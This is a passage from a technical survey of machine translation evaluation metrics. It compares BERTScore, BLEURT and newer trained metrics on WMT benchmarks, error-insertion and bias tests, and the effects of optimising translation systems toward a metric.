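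The segment column has a very narrow range. The source-only control does not use the translation, so it gives every translation of a source the same score and every pair is a tie. It still scores 0.680 for English to Spanish, because the raters also scored 68% of those pairs as ties. Many of the Spanish translations had no marked errors. The best of the 26 metrics reached 0.689 on that task, with BERTScore at 0.682 and BLEURT-20 at 0.681. BERTScore's segment average of 0.523 is only 0.008 above the source-only control's.

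### Losing to a control that sees only the translation

The control sentinel-cand-mqm scores the candidate without seeing the source or the reference, so it can't detect that *4 June* should have been *4 May*. It learned what good and bad translations tend to look like from WMT ratings for 2017 to 2022, and its purpose in the contest is to expose weaknesses in the test. It still scored higher than BERTScore overall, 0.650 to 0.617.

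A fluent translation is often accurate too, since weak systems make both kinds of mistake. A model that scores only fluency and style can therefore agree with raters fairly often. BERTScore's result does not show that it detects errors of meaning, because a control model that cannot check meaning did better. The control would still be useless in practice, because it would give a high score to any well-written sentence, even one on an unrelated subject. BERTScore would usually give an unrelated sentence a low score.

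The control also has a head start, since it was trained on ratings and BERTScore was not. BLEURT-20 was trained on ratings too, so it makes for a fairer comparison:

| Task | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | Candidate-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, systems | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.822 |
| English–German, segments | 0.435 | 0.486 | 0.517 |
| English–Spanish, systems | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
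| English–Spanish, segments | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Japanese–Chinese, systems | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| Japanese–Chinese, segments | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.481 |

BLEURT-20 leads on three of the six tasks. Its overall lead depends on the Japanese-to-Chinese systems, where the control does badly. Without that task, the control would average 0.658 and BLEURT-20 0.645. The English–Spanish systems are the worst case for both metrics. The control leads BLEURT-20 by 0.090 and BERTScore by 0.198 on that task, even though both metrics use a professional reference.

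### How large a difference in score matters

Freitag and colleagues also estimated how large the gap between two systems' metric scores must be to be meaningful. They checked whether each pair of systems had significantly different MQM scores. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference for any gap in metric scores, and found the gap at which it reaches 80%. They repeated the procedure with the metric's own significance test in place of the human scores.

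| Gap needed for 80% confidence | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, by its own test | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0044 |
| BERTScore, by human scores | 0.0099 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| BLEURT-20, by its own test | 0.0056 | 0.0053 | 0.0068 |
| BLEURT-20, by human scores | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

If two English–German systems differ by 0.004 in BERTScore, the difference is probably statistically significant, meaning that a different sample of sentences would probably show it again. But it would have to be more than twice as large before one could expect professional translators to see a significant difference. For BLEURT-20, the gap that matters to people is roughly three to four times the gap that a significance test on its scores detects.

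The thresholds apply only to the organisers' configurations, not to BERTScore with another encoder or with rescaling. They are also rough. When Freitag and colleagues left out one system at a time, the share of correct predictions for BERTScore ranged from 50% to 100%. They warn against using the thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

### The metrics that overtook them

Most of the metrics ahead of BLEURT-20 in 2024 extend its approach with larger models and better ratings.

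- COMET-22 compares vectors of the source, candidate and reference. XCOMET also marks the errors it finds, and it learned from MQM annotations as well as from DA ratings. CometKiwi, a sibling, reads the candidate together with the source and needs no reference.
- MetricX-24, as Juraska and colleagues describe it, reads source, candidate and reference as one sequence, much as BLEURT reads two texts. It starts from mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as BERT-large, and training on DA ratings comes before training on MQM scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* replaces mT5 with Google's Gemma 3 and adds a label to the input that tells the model which kind of human score to predict.
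- GEMBA-ESA asks a general language model from the GPT-4 family to list the errors in a translation and then to give a score. Nobody trained it on ratings for this purpose.
- MetaMetrics-MT is a weighted sum of other metrics. Anugraha and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best agreement with MQM ratings from 2020 to 2022.

The search for the weights in MetaMetrics-MT tested whether the older metrics add anything to the newer ones. It covered nine metrics, including BERTScore's precision and F1 and BLEURT-20. The largest version of MetricX-23 received a weight of 1, XCOMET 0.27, COMET 0.21 and the rest zero. So BERTScore and BLEURT seem to contain nothing useful that the other three lack. But MetricX-23 had been trained on MQM ratings from 2020 and 2021, which were also among the ratings used for the search. It probably agreed with those ratings more closely than it would have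 with new ones, which would have left less for the other metrics to add.

WMT has also moved on to other metrics. For the 2025 translation contest, the organisers needed an automatic ranking to decide which systems would go to human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how they combined MetricX-24, XCOMET, CometKiwi and GEMBA-ESA, which they ran with two language models. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, they did not trust any of these metrics and instead used chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and word pairs.

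### The surprise of 2025

Lavie and colleagues report that the older metrics did much better in the 2025 metrics round on the 14 language pairs that had references. They measured agreement as in 2024, but mostly against Error Span Annotation instead of MQM.

| Metric | Whole systems | Segments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref (prompted o3, with reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
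| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.662 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.593 |
| Candidate-only control | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |

The organisers did not run BLEURT. BERTScore ranked above COMET-22 and MetricX-25 at both levels and beat the candidate-only control by a wide margin. At segment level it was in the third group from the top, behind chrF and YiSi-1, a close relative of BERTScore that now uses contextual embeddings.

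This result does little to vindicate BERTScore, because BLEU matched it on whole systems and trailed it by only 0.010 on segments. Whatever changed in 2025 favoured metrics that compare the candidate with a reference by a fixed rule, including those that only count shared characters.

Lavie and colleagues call the outcome surprising and offer possible reasons. They had deliberately chosen source texts that are hard to translate, the segments were paragraphs, there were fewer segments per language pair than in the past, and the languages and translation quality varied more. They also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible by replacing it with ordinary pairwise accuracy. BERTScore's result changed from 0.770 to 0.772, and no metric's result changed by more than 0.033.

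Another check, which explained more, left out translation systems that had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics, since this can mislead the metrics they were tuned on. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on whole systems and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BERTScore fell from 0.770 to 0.764. The trained metrics caught up with BERTScore but didn't regain the lead they had held in 2024.

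MetricX-25's gains on the 2024 data did not carry over either. Its segment accuracy had risen from 0.539 to 0.577 for Japanese to Chinese and from 0.532 to 0.555 for English to German, but its developers also used the 2024 data to decide when to stop training.

The prompted language models were best at ranking whole systems but poor at scoring individual segments. Part of this weakness probably comes from the setup, since GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were not given a reference. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.549 on segments with the reference and 0.499 without it. All of these models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

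### The choice of agreement measure

The rankings also depend on how one measures agreement on single translations. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, argue that the segment accuracy used in 2024 and 2025 gives too much weight to trivial differences. It counts every pair of translations equally, whether they differ by a comma or one of them reverses the meaning of the source.

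Take four translations of one sentence with MQM scores of 0, −1, −2 and −10, and two imaginary metrics:

| Translation | Human score | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| D | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Metric 1 orders A, B and C correctly but ranks D, by far the worst, first. Metric 2 correctly ranks D last but reverses the order of the other three. Both have the same accuracy, with three of the six pairs ordered correctly, but the Pearson correlation with the human scores is −0.65 for Metric 1 and 0.94 for Metric 2.

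DiIanni and Deutsch propose a measure called *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), which applies this idea to a whole test set. For every source *i* and every two of its translations *a* and *b*, it takes the difference between their metric scores *x* and the difference between their human scores *y*. It then computes a single correlation over all these differences:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_{a,b}(x_{ia}-x_{ib})(y_{ia}-y_{ib})}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_{a,b}(x_{ia}-x_{ib})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_{a,b}(y_{ia}-y_{ib})^2}}$$

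PDP counts each pair in both orders, so the differences average zero and the formula doesn't need to subtract means. It compares only translations of the same source, whereas a Pearson correlation over all scores at once (Global Pearson) also compares translations of different sources. PDP also pools the evidence from all sources. Segment-Wise Pearson instead computes a correlation for each source and averages the results, so one small error among otherwise perfect translations can count as an extreme value.

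DiIanni and Deutsch applied all four measures to the 26 metrics on the 2024 English–German data. The entries are ranks:

| Metric | Segment-Wise Pearson | Global Pearson | Segment accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| BERTScore | 18 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Candidate-only control | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
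| Source-only control | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

BLEURT-20 can rank sixth or thirteenth on the same scores and human annotations, depending on how agreement is measured. It stays ahead of BERTScore under all four measures, although the two are close by PDP, at 0.281 and 0.241. PDP is also the only measure by which BERTScore beats the candidate-only control. The Global Pearson column supports the suspicion about BLEURT's lead in tau. When a measure compares translations of different sources, a control that doesn't use the translation ranks above BERTScore because it can predict which sources are hard.

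To find out what each measure rewards, DiIanni and Deutsch built an imaginary detector for each type of MQM error that finds every error of that type and no others. Segment accuracy favoured detectors of frequent errors, while PDP favoured detectors of errors with heavy penalties. The rank correlation between a detector's PDP and the average penalty for its error type was 0.74, compared with 0.30 for segment accuracy. This would explain why the candidate-only control, which probably detects many small slips of style, ranked high.

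DiIanni and Deutsch also ranked repeated human annotations as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, the second and third rounds of annotation came first and second by PDP, but fifth and eighth by segment accuracy. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, a 2025 paper, added human annotators to the rankings from several WMT rounds and found that, by the 2024 measures, the best metrics may already match people. DiIanni and Deutsch assume that people are still the better judges, so they attribute such results to a fault in the measures.

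The case for PDP depends partly on that assumption, and on the belief that the candidate-only control ought to rank low. If both are true, PDP is the better measure, but its good results cannot be used as evidence for them. The penalties in the detector test also only partly reflect what annotators think, because MQM by convention penalises a major error five times as heavily as a minor one. A single extreme score can distort PDP but hardly affects segment accuracy. Deutsch co-wrote the work that introduced segment accuracy with calibrated ties and is an organiser of the WMT metrics task, which kept that measure in 2025.

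## Which errors do they miss, and which harmless changes do they punish?

A metric's scores can agree well with human ratings overall even if it misses every wrong date, as long as wrong dates are rare in the test data. To find such gaps, researchers insert errors into texts and measure how the scores change.

### Scrambled words and wrong facts

The BERTScore paper includes a test of this kind, using 667 examples from PAWS, the set of scrambled sentence pairs, and, for comparison, 5,000 ordinary question pairs from Quora. The figures again show how often a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

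| Metric | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| chrF++ | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.777 | 0.693 |

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L fall almost to chance on PAWS, while BERTScore stays well above it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore is more robust than the other metrics. It does score highest on PAWS, 0.035 above CharacTER, which counts the character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. But BERTScore's score drops by 0.076 from Quora to PAWS, while CharacTER's drops by only 0.048. BERTScore's 0.685 on PAWS also means that it ranks a false paraphrase above a true one in about three in ten comparisons.

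Zhang and colleagues also list individual failures in an appendix. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations from WMT 2016 by human rating, by BERTScore and by BLEU, with 1 as the best, and selected sentences where the rankings disagree.

| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of *the German language* | lack of knowledge of *English* | 558 | 131 | 313 |
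| On *Monday* night | in the night of *Tuesday* | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| His car was still *running* in the driveway | His car was still in the driveway | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| *They* got nothing | *You* got nothing | 428 | 174 | 318 |
| about *5ft 11in* tall | about *1,80 metres* in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| *multiple* variables *at play* | *several* variables *play a role* | 30 | 446 | 552 |

(The first five rows show only excerpts or key words from longer sentences.) Raters ranked the sentence about English third from the bottom, but BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. In the last two rows, BERTScore makes the opposite mistake and ranks good translations too low. Five foot eleven is the same height as 1.80 metres, yet only nine of the 560 translations got a lower BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues chose these sentences because the two rankings disagree, so the list doesn't show how common such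 failures are.

### Why a near neighbour hides an error

Both mistakes follow from the matching rule. Suppose a reference has 20 tokens, and a correctly translated token matches its counterpart at 0.98 on average. A translation gets the weekday wrong, and the vectors of *Monday* and *Tuesday* have a similarity of 0.92. (All these similarities are invented.) The error costs

(0.98 − 0.92) / 20 = 0.003

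Another translation gets every fact right but replaces six of the 20 words with synonyms that match at 0.85. It loses

6 × (0.98 − 0.85) / 20 = 0.039

The faithful paraphrase loses 13 times as much as the sentence with the wrong day. As with the wrong month in the bridge example, averaging dilutes the error, and the right and wrong days have similar vectors. BERT gives similar vectors to words that fit the same blanks, so cosine similarity can't distinguish words that mean nearly the same, like *foreign* and *imported*, from words that exclude each other, like *Monday* and *Tuesday*.

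Idf weighting helps little. It could triple the weight of a rare word such as a surname, but that weight multiplies a shortfall of only 0.06. On PAWS, where both sentences use the same words, idf raised BERTScore by 0.008.

BERTScore can also punish harmless changes in how heights and other quantities are written. It compares tokens one by one, and no single token in *1.80 metres* means the same as *5*, *ft*, *11* or *in*. Recognising that the two heights are equal takes a unit conversion, which the matching rule cannot do.

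### Damaging a good translation

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* describes a larger set of such tests. The researchers took texts with at least two human versions and scored one version against the others. Then they damaged that version in one of 18 ways and scored it again. Ten kinds of damage affect fluency (removing articles, for example) and eight affect consistency (such as negating sentences or switching names). A metric fails a test if the damaged texts don't score lower on average than the intact ones, or if more damage doesn't lower the score further. The data were 1,000 German-to-English sentences, 100 paragraphs from TED talks and 100 news summaries.

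BERTScore passed 17 of the 18 tests, including negation. It failed only truncation, because cutting off the end of a summary did not lower its F1. Summaries of the same article tend to overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so removing the ending raises precision, which offsets the lower recall. No metric failed this test on the single sentences from WMT, where the two human versions were nearly alike, but some did on the longer TED paragraphs.

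In a separate test, the whole news article served as its own summary. BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332 because an article contains nearly everything in its summary, while F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. Recall was the BERTScore version that agreed best with raters on image captions, so a developer who uses it for another task should also check the length of the outputs.

BLEURT passed the standard tests too, but its scores changed oddly when the researchers repeated the last four words of a translation. The intact translations scored 0.716, compared with 0.666 after ten repetitions, 0.683 after twenty and 0.689 after thirty. A translation with thirty repetitions is plainly worse than one with ten, yet its score dropped only about half as much.

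A test of this sort is easy to pass, because any fall in the average score counts, however small. BERTScore can still fail on individual sentences, and the researchers wrote a program to find such cases. It starts from a good translation and tries deleting each token or replacing it with one of up to 16 candidates. Half of these are RoBERTa's guesses for the gap, and half are the token's nearest neighbours in RoBERTa's vocabulary. The program keeps whichever change leaves BERTScore highest, then repeats the process. The changes that most easily avoided a penalty were to articles, numbers and pronouns. In the four published examples (*a* to *an*, *seven* to *eight*, *this* to *these*, *he* to *they*), the score rose by between 0.17% and 0.52%.

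When the researchers turned these examples into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to all the WMT sentences, BERTScore no longer failed. The weakness depends on the particular sentence, so users can't correct for it with a simple check, and the published examples overstate how often BERTScore misses a changed pronoun.

### An error against a paraphrase

Chen and Eger's test in *MENLI* is much harder than checking whether an error lowers the score. It compares a metric's scores for a paraphrase of the reference and a near copy with a planted error, and the metric fails if the near copy scores at least as high. For example, if the reference puts a country's trade at *$100 billion a year*, the paraphrase might have *one hundred billion dollars* and the near copy *$814 billion*.

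A program introduces nine kinds of error that affect the meaning. It adds a noun, drops 1% to 20% of the words, swaps a noun, a verb or an adjective for a random one, adds or removes a negation, or changes the numbers, the pronouns or a name. Three more kinds affect fluency: shuffled words, a typing error, and a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The paraphrases come from PAWS, where people judged them, or from translating the reference into German and back. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

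| Metric | Correct choices, all 12 errors | Correct choices, 9 errors of meaning | Correlation with raters, single WMT sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 |
| MoverScore | 48.3% | 46.9% | 0.567 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 67.0% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

(COMET's percentages come from only two of the datasets, because it also needs the source text.)

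BLEU scores far below chance because the test is designed so that the near copy shares more words with the reference. BLEURT beats BERTScore by 19 points on errors of meaning, which is good evidence that training on human ratings teaches a metric to judge more than resemblance to the reference. If all 12 kinds of error count equally, though, the two columns imply that BLEURT was right only about 60% of the time on the three fluency errors, and BERTScore about 78%.

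Accuracy varied widely by kind of error. BLEURT and COMET were right in roughly 80% to 100% of cases when words were missing, added or shuffled. Most of the standard metrics did badly on names, numbers and pronouns, with accuracies from about 29% to 70%. This is consistent with the matching rule, because these errors replace a word with a similar one, while a missing word has no counterpart and lowers the score more.

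Of the metrics in the table, the entailment model is the most reliable judge of errors but the second worst at agreeing with raters on real translations. Raters care about many things besides contradictions, and an entailment model gives roughly random answers on fluency. Combining BERTScore with an entailment model works better than using either alone. With a weight of 0.2 on the entailment model, BERTScore's accuracy on the planted errors rose by about 24%, to roughly 81%, and its correlation with raters rose by about 4%. The same mixture improved BLEURT's accuracy on the errors but slightly lowered its correlation with raters.

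Chen and Eger's results look very different from those of Karpinska and colleagues (2022), who found that recent metrics were correct more than 95% of the time on most kinds of error. The results differ because the tests do. Karpinska and colleagues compared an ordinary translation with a damaged version of itself, so a metric only had to score the damaged version lower. In Chen and Eger's test, a metric had to penalize an error more than a change of wording. Developers face both situations. Comparing two versions of one system, whose outputs are often nearly identical, is closer to Karpinska and colleagues' easier test. Comparing two unrelated systems, one of which stays close to the reference's wording while the other is freer but more accurate, is closer to Chen and Eger's harder one.

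### Errors in the reference

The tests so far depend on the reference being right. BERTScore and BLEURT compare a translation with the reference and never use the source text, so a correct translation loses points if the reference has the wrong name. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) counted reference errors in nine sets of WMT references from 2022 to 2024. Professional annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the set. Only three of the sets list errors in names separately, and in those three, such errors made up 2.6% to 14.7% of all errors.

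Kim and colleagues then took 705 English segments with corrected human translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and deliberately damaged each of these reference translations in seven ways. The translation being scored stayed the same. A metric fails on a segment if it scores the translation higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. BERTScore used a multilingual encoder, and the study did not include BLEURT.

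| Damage to the reference | BERTScore | chrF | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Fragments of the source text left in | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole reference in a third language | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Neighbouring segment in its place | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added at the end | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Names swapped for other names | 95% | 98% | 23% |

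BERTScore does well in the negation row, but the failure rate records only the direction of the change, not its size. A reference with the opposite meaning lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average. Typing errors at the lightest of three levels, which don't change the meaning, lowered it by 0.068, about six times as much.

The most striking result, in the last row, comes from swapping names. Kim and colleagues found the names with a standard language-processing tool and had GPT-5.5 propose others of the same type, so that a painting by Vicente Siso might become one by Pablo Picasso. BERTScore then rated the translation higher in 95% of cases. They conclude that no metric can detect a swapped name, and report that the swaps changed BERTScore's order for five to seven of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

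The changed names may not have caused this. If a translation has the right name and the reference now has a different one, the two texts share fewer characters, so chrF should fall. Instead, it rose by 43 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one published example, the clean German reference for a sentence about battery life has 12 words, while the version with the swapped name has seven and uses a different verb and construction. The second version appears to come from another translation, and its wording may be closer to what machines produce, which could explain the rise.

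Kim and colleagues' results for different numbers of swapped names fit this reading. From the fewest swaps to the most, the rise in chrF shrank from 49 points to 33, and BERTScore's failure rate fell from 98% to 92%. If wrong names raised the scores, more of them should have raised the scores further. A fixed advantage from the different wording, minus a small penalty for each wrong name, would explain the pattern. So the 95% failure rate probably reflects mostly how they built the references. Chen and Eger's test, which changes only one name in the near copy, is better evidence that names are a weak point, and it gives a smaller failure rate.

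### Punishing small changes too much

A metric can fail Chen and Eger's test by lowering the score too little for the error or too much for the paraphrase. Huang and Baldwin studied excessive penalties directly. They took about 19,000 German-to-English translations from WMT 2012, 2017 and 2022 and rescaled each metric's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four search programs then made small changes to each translation to find a version that scored more than one standard deviation lower. To keep the translations readable, the programs rejected any version that was much less probable than the original under GPT-2, a small language model.

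The searches produced 102,176 altered translations. The table shows the share of translations for which each kind of search succeeded, as a range over the three years.

| Kind of change | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced, inserted or merged by mask-filling | 99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Words replaced, found by a genetic algorithm | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Words deleted | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
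| Characters changed | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

Programs that insert and replace words can lower the BERTScore or BLEURT score of almost any translation by a full standard deviation. The lower score may be correct, because the programs were allowed to change the translation's meaning. Huang and Baldwin therefore asked people to rate how well a balanced sample preserved the meaning of the reference, and collected 2,800 ratings each for the original and altered translations.

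In one example, the reference describes cooking without an oven, with *just a large pot*, and the altered translation has *just a large casserole*. The human rating fell by 0.95 standard deviations and COMET's score by 2.44. Over the whole sample, Huang and Baldwin compared the drop in the metric's score with the drop in human ratings for every combination of three metrics, three years and four kinds of search. The metric's drop was significantly larger in 25 of the 36 combinations.

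The experiment shows that unduly punished sentences are easy to find, which matters to anyone who uses the score to train or tune a system, but it doesn't show that the metrics are too harsh on average. Every altered translation in the sample was chosen because it had lowered the metric's score by more than a standard deviation, and human ratings played no part in the selection. Even a metric that was too lenient as often as it was too harsh would look harsh on sentences selected this way.

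The difference between the years is harder to attribute to the filter, which was the same each time. On the 2022 translations, which were the best, word replacement lowered the correlation between metric and raters by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin suggest that both metrics learned from the translations of earlier years and cannot generalise easily to good translations with a small flaw. They recommend adding altered sentences like theirs to the training data. BLEURT's synthetic stage already uses millions of mask-filled sentences, but these come from Wikipedia, and their targets are other metrics' scores instead of human ratings.

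### BERTScore against itself

BERTScore can compare any two texts, so Huang and Baldwin also tested whether its scores are consistent with one another. They looked for alterations that lowered the score by less than 0.3 standard deviations when the altered translation was compared with the original, but by more than 0.4 when each was compared with the reference.

One of the translations they found mentions *a lot of Latin American ingredients* in a piece of music, and the alteration inserts the word *good*. The altered sentence loses 0.27 when scored against the original translation, but it scores 0.40 lower than the original when both are scored against the reference. Ordinary distances can't behave this way, because if two towns are 27 kilometres apart, their distances from a third town can't differ by 40 kilometres.

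Such cases were rare. Mask-filling found them for 2.6% to 5.8% of the sampled translations, depending on the year. The other word-level searches found them for less than 2%, and character changes produced none. A similar search with a symmetric variant of BLEURT found nothing in preliminary experiments.

Part of the cause is probably that cosine similarity falls slowly when two vectors are close and faster when they are further apart. If a token's vector starts out identical to the reference token's and turns by 10 degrees, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.985, a loss of 0.015. If the two vectors are already 20 degrees apart and the token's vector turns 10 degrees further away, the similarity falls from 0.940 to 0.866, a loss of 0.074, which is nearly five times as large. This would happen with any encoder, and it would also make BERTScore penalize small changes more heavily in translations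 that already differ from the reference in wording.

### Changes of gender, race and age

Some changes to a candidate should not affect its score, such as replacing *she* with *he* when the reference doesn't specify a nurse's gender. *BERTScore is Unfair*, the source of that example, uses pairs of candidates in which one fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. The pairs cover six attributes: gender (396 pairs), race (179), socioeconomic status (130), religion (105), age (71) and physical appearance (62).

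The researchers made the references neutral. For gender, they replaced the pronoun with the noun it stands for. For the other attributes, they dropped the identifying word (*old people* became *people*) or used a more general one (*the jew* became *the religious person*). The gender pairs give the cleanest comparison. In one of the other pairs, the candidate mentions an *apartment* and the reference a *house*, and it isn't obvious that every kind of home should match *house* equally well.

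To compare metrics, the researchers stretched each metric's scores on a dataset to run from 0 to 100 and averaged the absolute difference within pairs:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat S_{i,1}-\hat S_{i,2}\right|$$

| Metric | Six attributes, average | Gender | Gender, when opposite differences cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 6.30 | 6.99 | 4.43 |
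| BLEURT | 14.15 | 27.08 | 7.92 |

BLEU does well here because it is crude. Neither *she* nor *he* occurs in the reference, so BLEU counts both as mismatches and the scores are equal.

The last column shows a second measure, in which preferences for and against the stereotype have opposite signs. BLEURT's figure is 70% lower on this measure. Most of its large differences between *he* and *she* therefore don't consistently favour the stereotype, and they would partly cancel out over a large test set. They would still distort the scores of single sentences, which the researchers also count as unfair.

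The type of metric mattered more than the encoder. BERTScore's average bias stayed between 5.1 and 6.3 on five encoders, from a small distilled BERT to RoBERTa-large. BLEURT's ranged from 9.8 to 15.2 on four encoders, including one with 4 million parameters and one with 579 million. On the same BERT-base encoder, gender bias was 8.73 for BERTScore and 29.97 for BLEURT, so most of BLEURT's bias must come from what it adds to the encoder. The researchers suspect the human ratings, but the synthetic training stage could also contribute, and the study doesn't separate the two.

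As a remedy, the researchers inserted *adapters*, small extra layers, into each layer of the encoder and trained only those. About 400,000 training examples consist of a sentence, a copy with the gender changed (*he* to *she*, *Michael* to *Elizabeth*) and a neutral reference. With *M* for the metric, *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the two sentences and *r* for the reference, the loss is

$$L_{\text{debias}} = \left(M(c_1, r) - M(c_2, r)\right)^2$$

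A second loss keeps the metric from changing in other respects by penalising any departure from its original scores on another 400,000 or so ordinary sentence pairs. The next table shows how the adapters affected gender bias and the correlation with raters' scores for whole systems in the WMT 2020 data.

| Metric | Gender bias, before → after | WMT 2020 correlation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
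| BERTScore, BERT-base | 8.73 → 4.21 | 0.796 → 0.794 |
| BERTScore, BERT-large | 4.39 → 2.69 | 0.796 → 0.792 |
| BLEURT, BERT-base | 29.97 → 10.46 | 0.766 → 0.807 |

BERTScore's bias fell by 39% to 52% with almost no loss of agreement. A simpler method for BERTScore is to replace the encoder with one trained on text with the genders randomly swapped. This reduced BERT-large's bias to 2.09, with a correlation of 0.794. The method doesn't work for BLEURT, which would have to be fine-tuned again from the new encoder.

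BLEURT's gain in agreement is surprising because the adapters were supposed to leave its other scores alone. Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from Polish and Inuktitut, two of the ten source languages, while the correlation for German fell from 0.832 to 0.758. Even with the adapters, BLEURT had a higher gender bias than unmodified BERTScore on the same encoder. The researchers trained and tested the adapters only for gender.

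## What happens when a translation system is optimised for these metrics?

Huang and Baldwin's search programs altered finished translations to find versions that a metric scores too low. Optimising a translation system for a metric is in effect a search for outputs that the metric scores highly, which include better translations but also anything else that the metric overrates.

### Training towards a metric, or choosing by it

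Ordinary training makes the reference translation more probable, word by word. *Minimum risk training* usually follows it, and makes whatever the metric scores well more probable. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

Here *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference translation, *ŷ* a candidate translation and *θ* the model's parameters. The loss Δ falls as the metric's score rises, and could be one minus the score. The sum can't cover all possible translations, so 𝒴(*x*) is a short list that the model produces.

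Suppose the list has three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the metric scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.40. If training moves 0.1 of the probability from the third candidate to the second, the risk drops to 0.35. The metric only has to return a number, so this works with both BLEU and BLEURT.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR decoding) leaves the model alone and changes how one picks its output. Translation systems normally use beam search, which looks for the translation that the model considers most probable. In MBR decoding, one samples many translations of the same sentence, scores each against all the samples as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average. With *u* for the metric and 𝓗 for the set of samples,

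$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{H}} u(h,y)$$

Take a German sentence that means the train was late, and three samples with invented scores:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *The train was late* | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B: *The train arrived late* | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| C: *The train was cancelled* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

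A wins without a human reference. But the method relies on the samples being mostly right. If the second sample had been *The train got cancelled*, and the two translations that mention a cancellation had scored 0.85 against each other, C would have won, 0.73 to A's 0.59.

### One hotel review for a third of the test set

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to find out what different metrics reward. They trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. Then they continued training each model on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. These are the changes when the metric was BLEURT-20:

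| Direction | BLEURT-20 | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | Steps to the highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −107.5% | −435.0% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −95.1% | −349.4% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −21.4% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
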